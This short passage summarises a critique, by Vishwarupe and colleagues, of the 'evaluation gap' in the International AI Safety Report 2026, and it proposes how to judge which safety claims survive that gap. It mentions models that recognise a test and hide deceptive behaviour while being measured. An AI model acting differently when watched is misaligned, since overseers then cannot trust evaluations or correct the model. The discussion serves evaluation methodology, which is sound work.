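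The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment for governments, describes an "evaluation gap" and warns that current methods can give unreliable assessments of how models behave in the real world. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that the report offers no way to decide which safety claims still hold despite the gap. In their view, a model that writes working attack code in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often a model deceives its users needs more support, because a model that recognises the test may hide the behaviour being measured. For such claims, they recommend reporting the test conditions with the result, and leaving the claim undetermined if nobody can construct a realistic version of the task for comparison.
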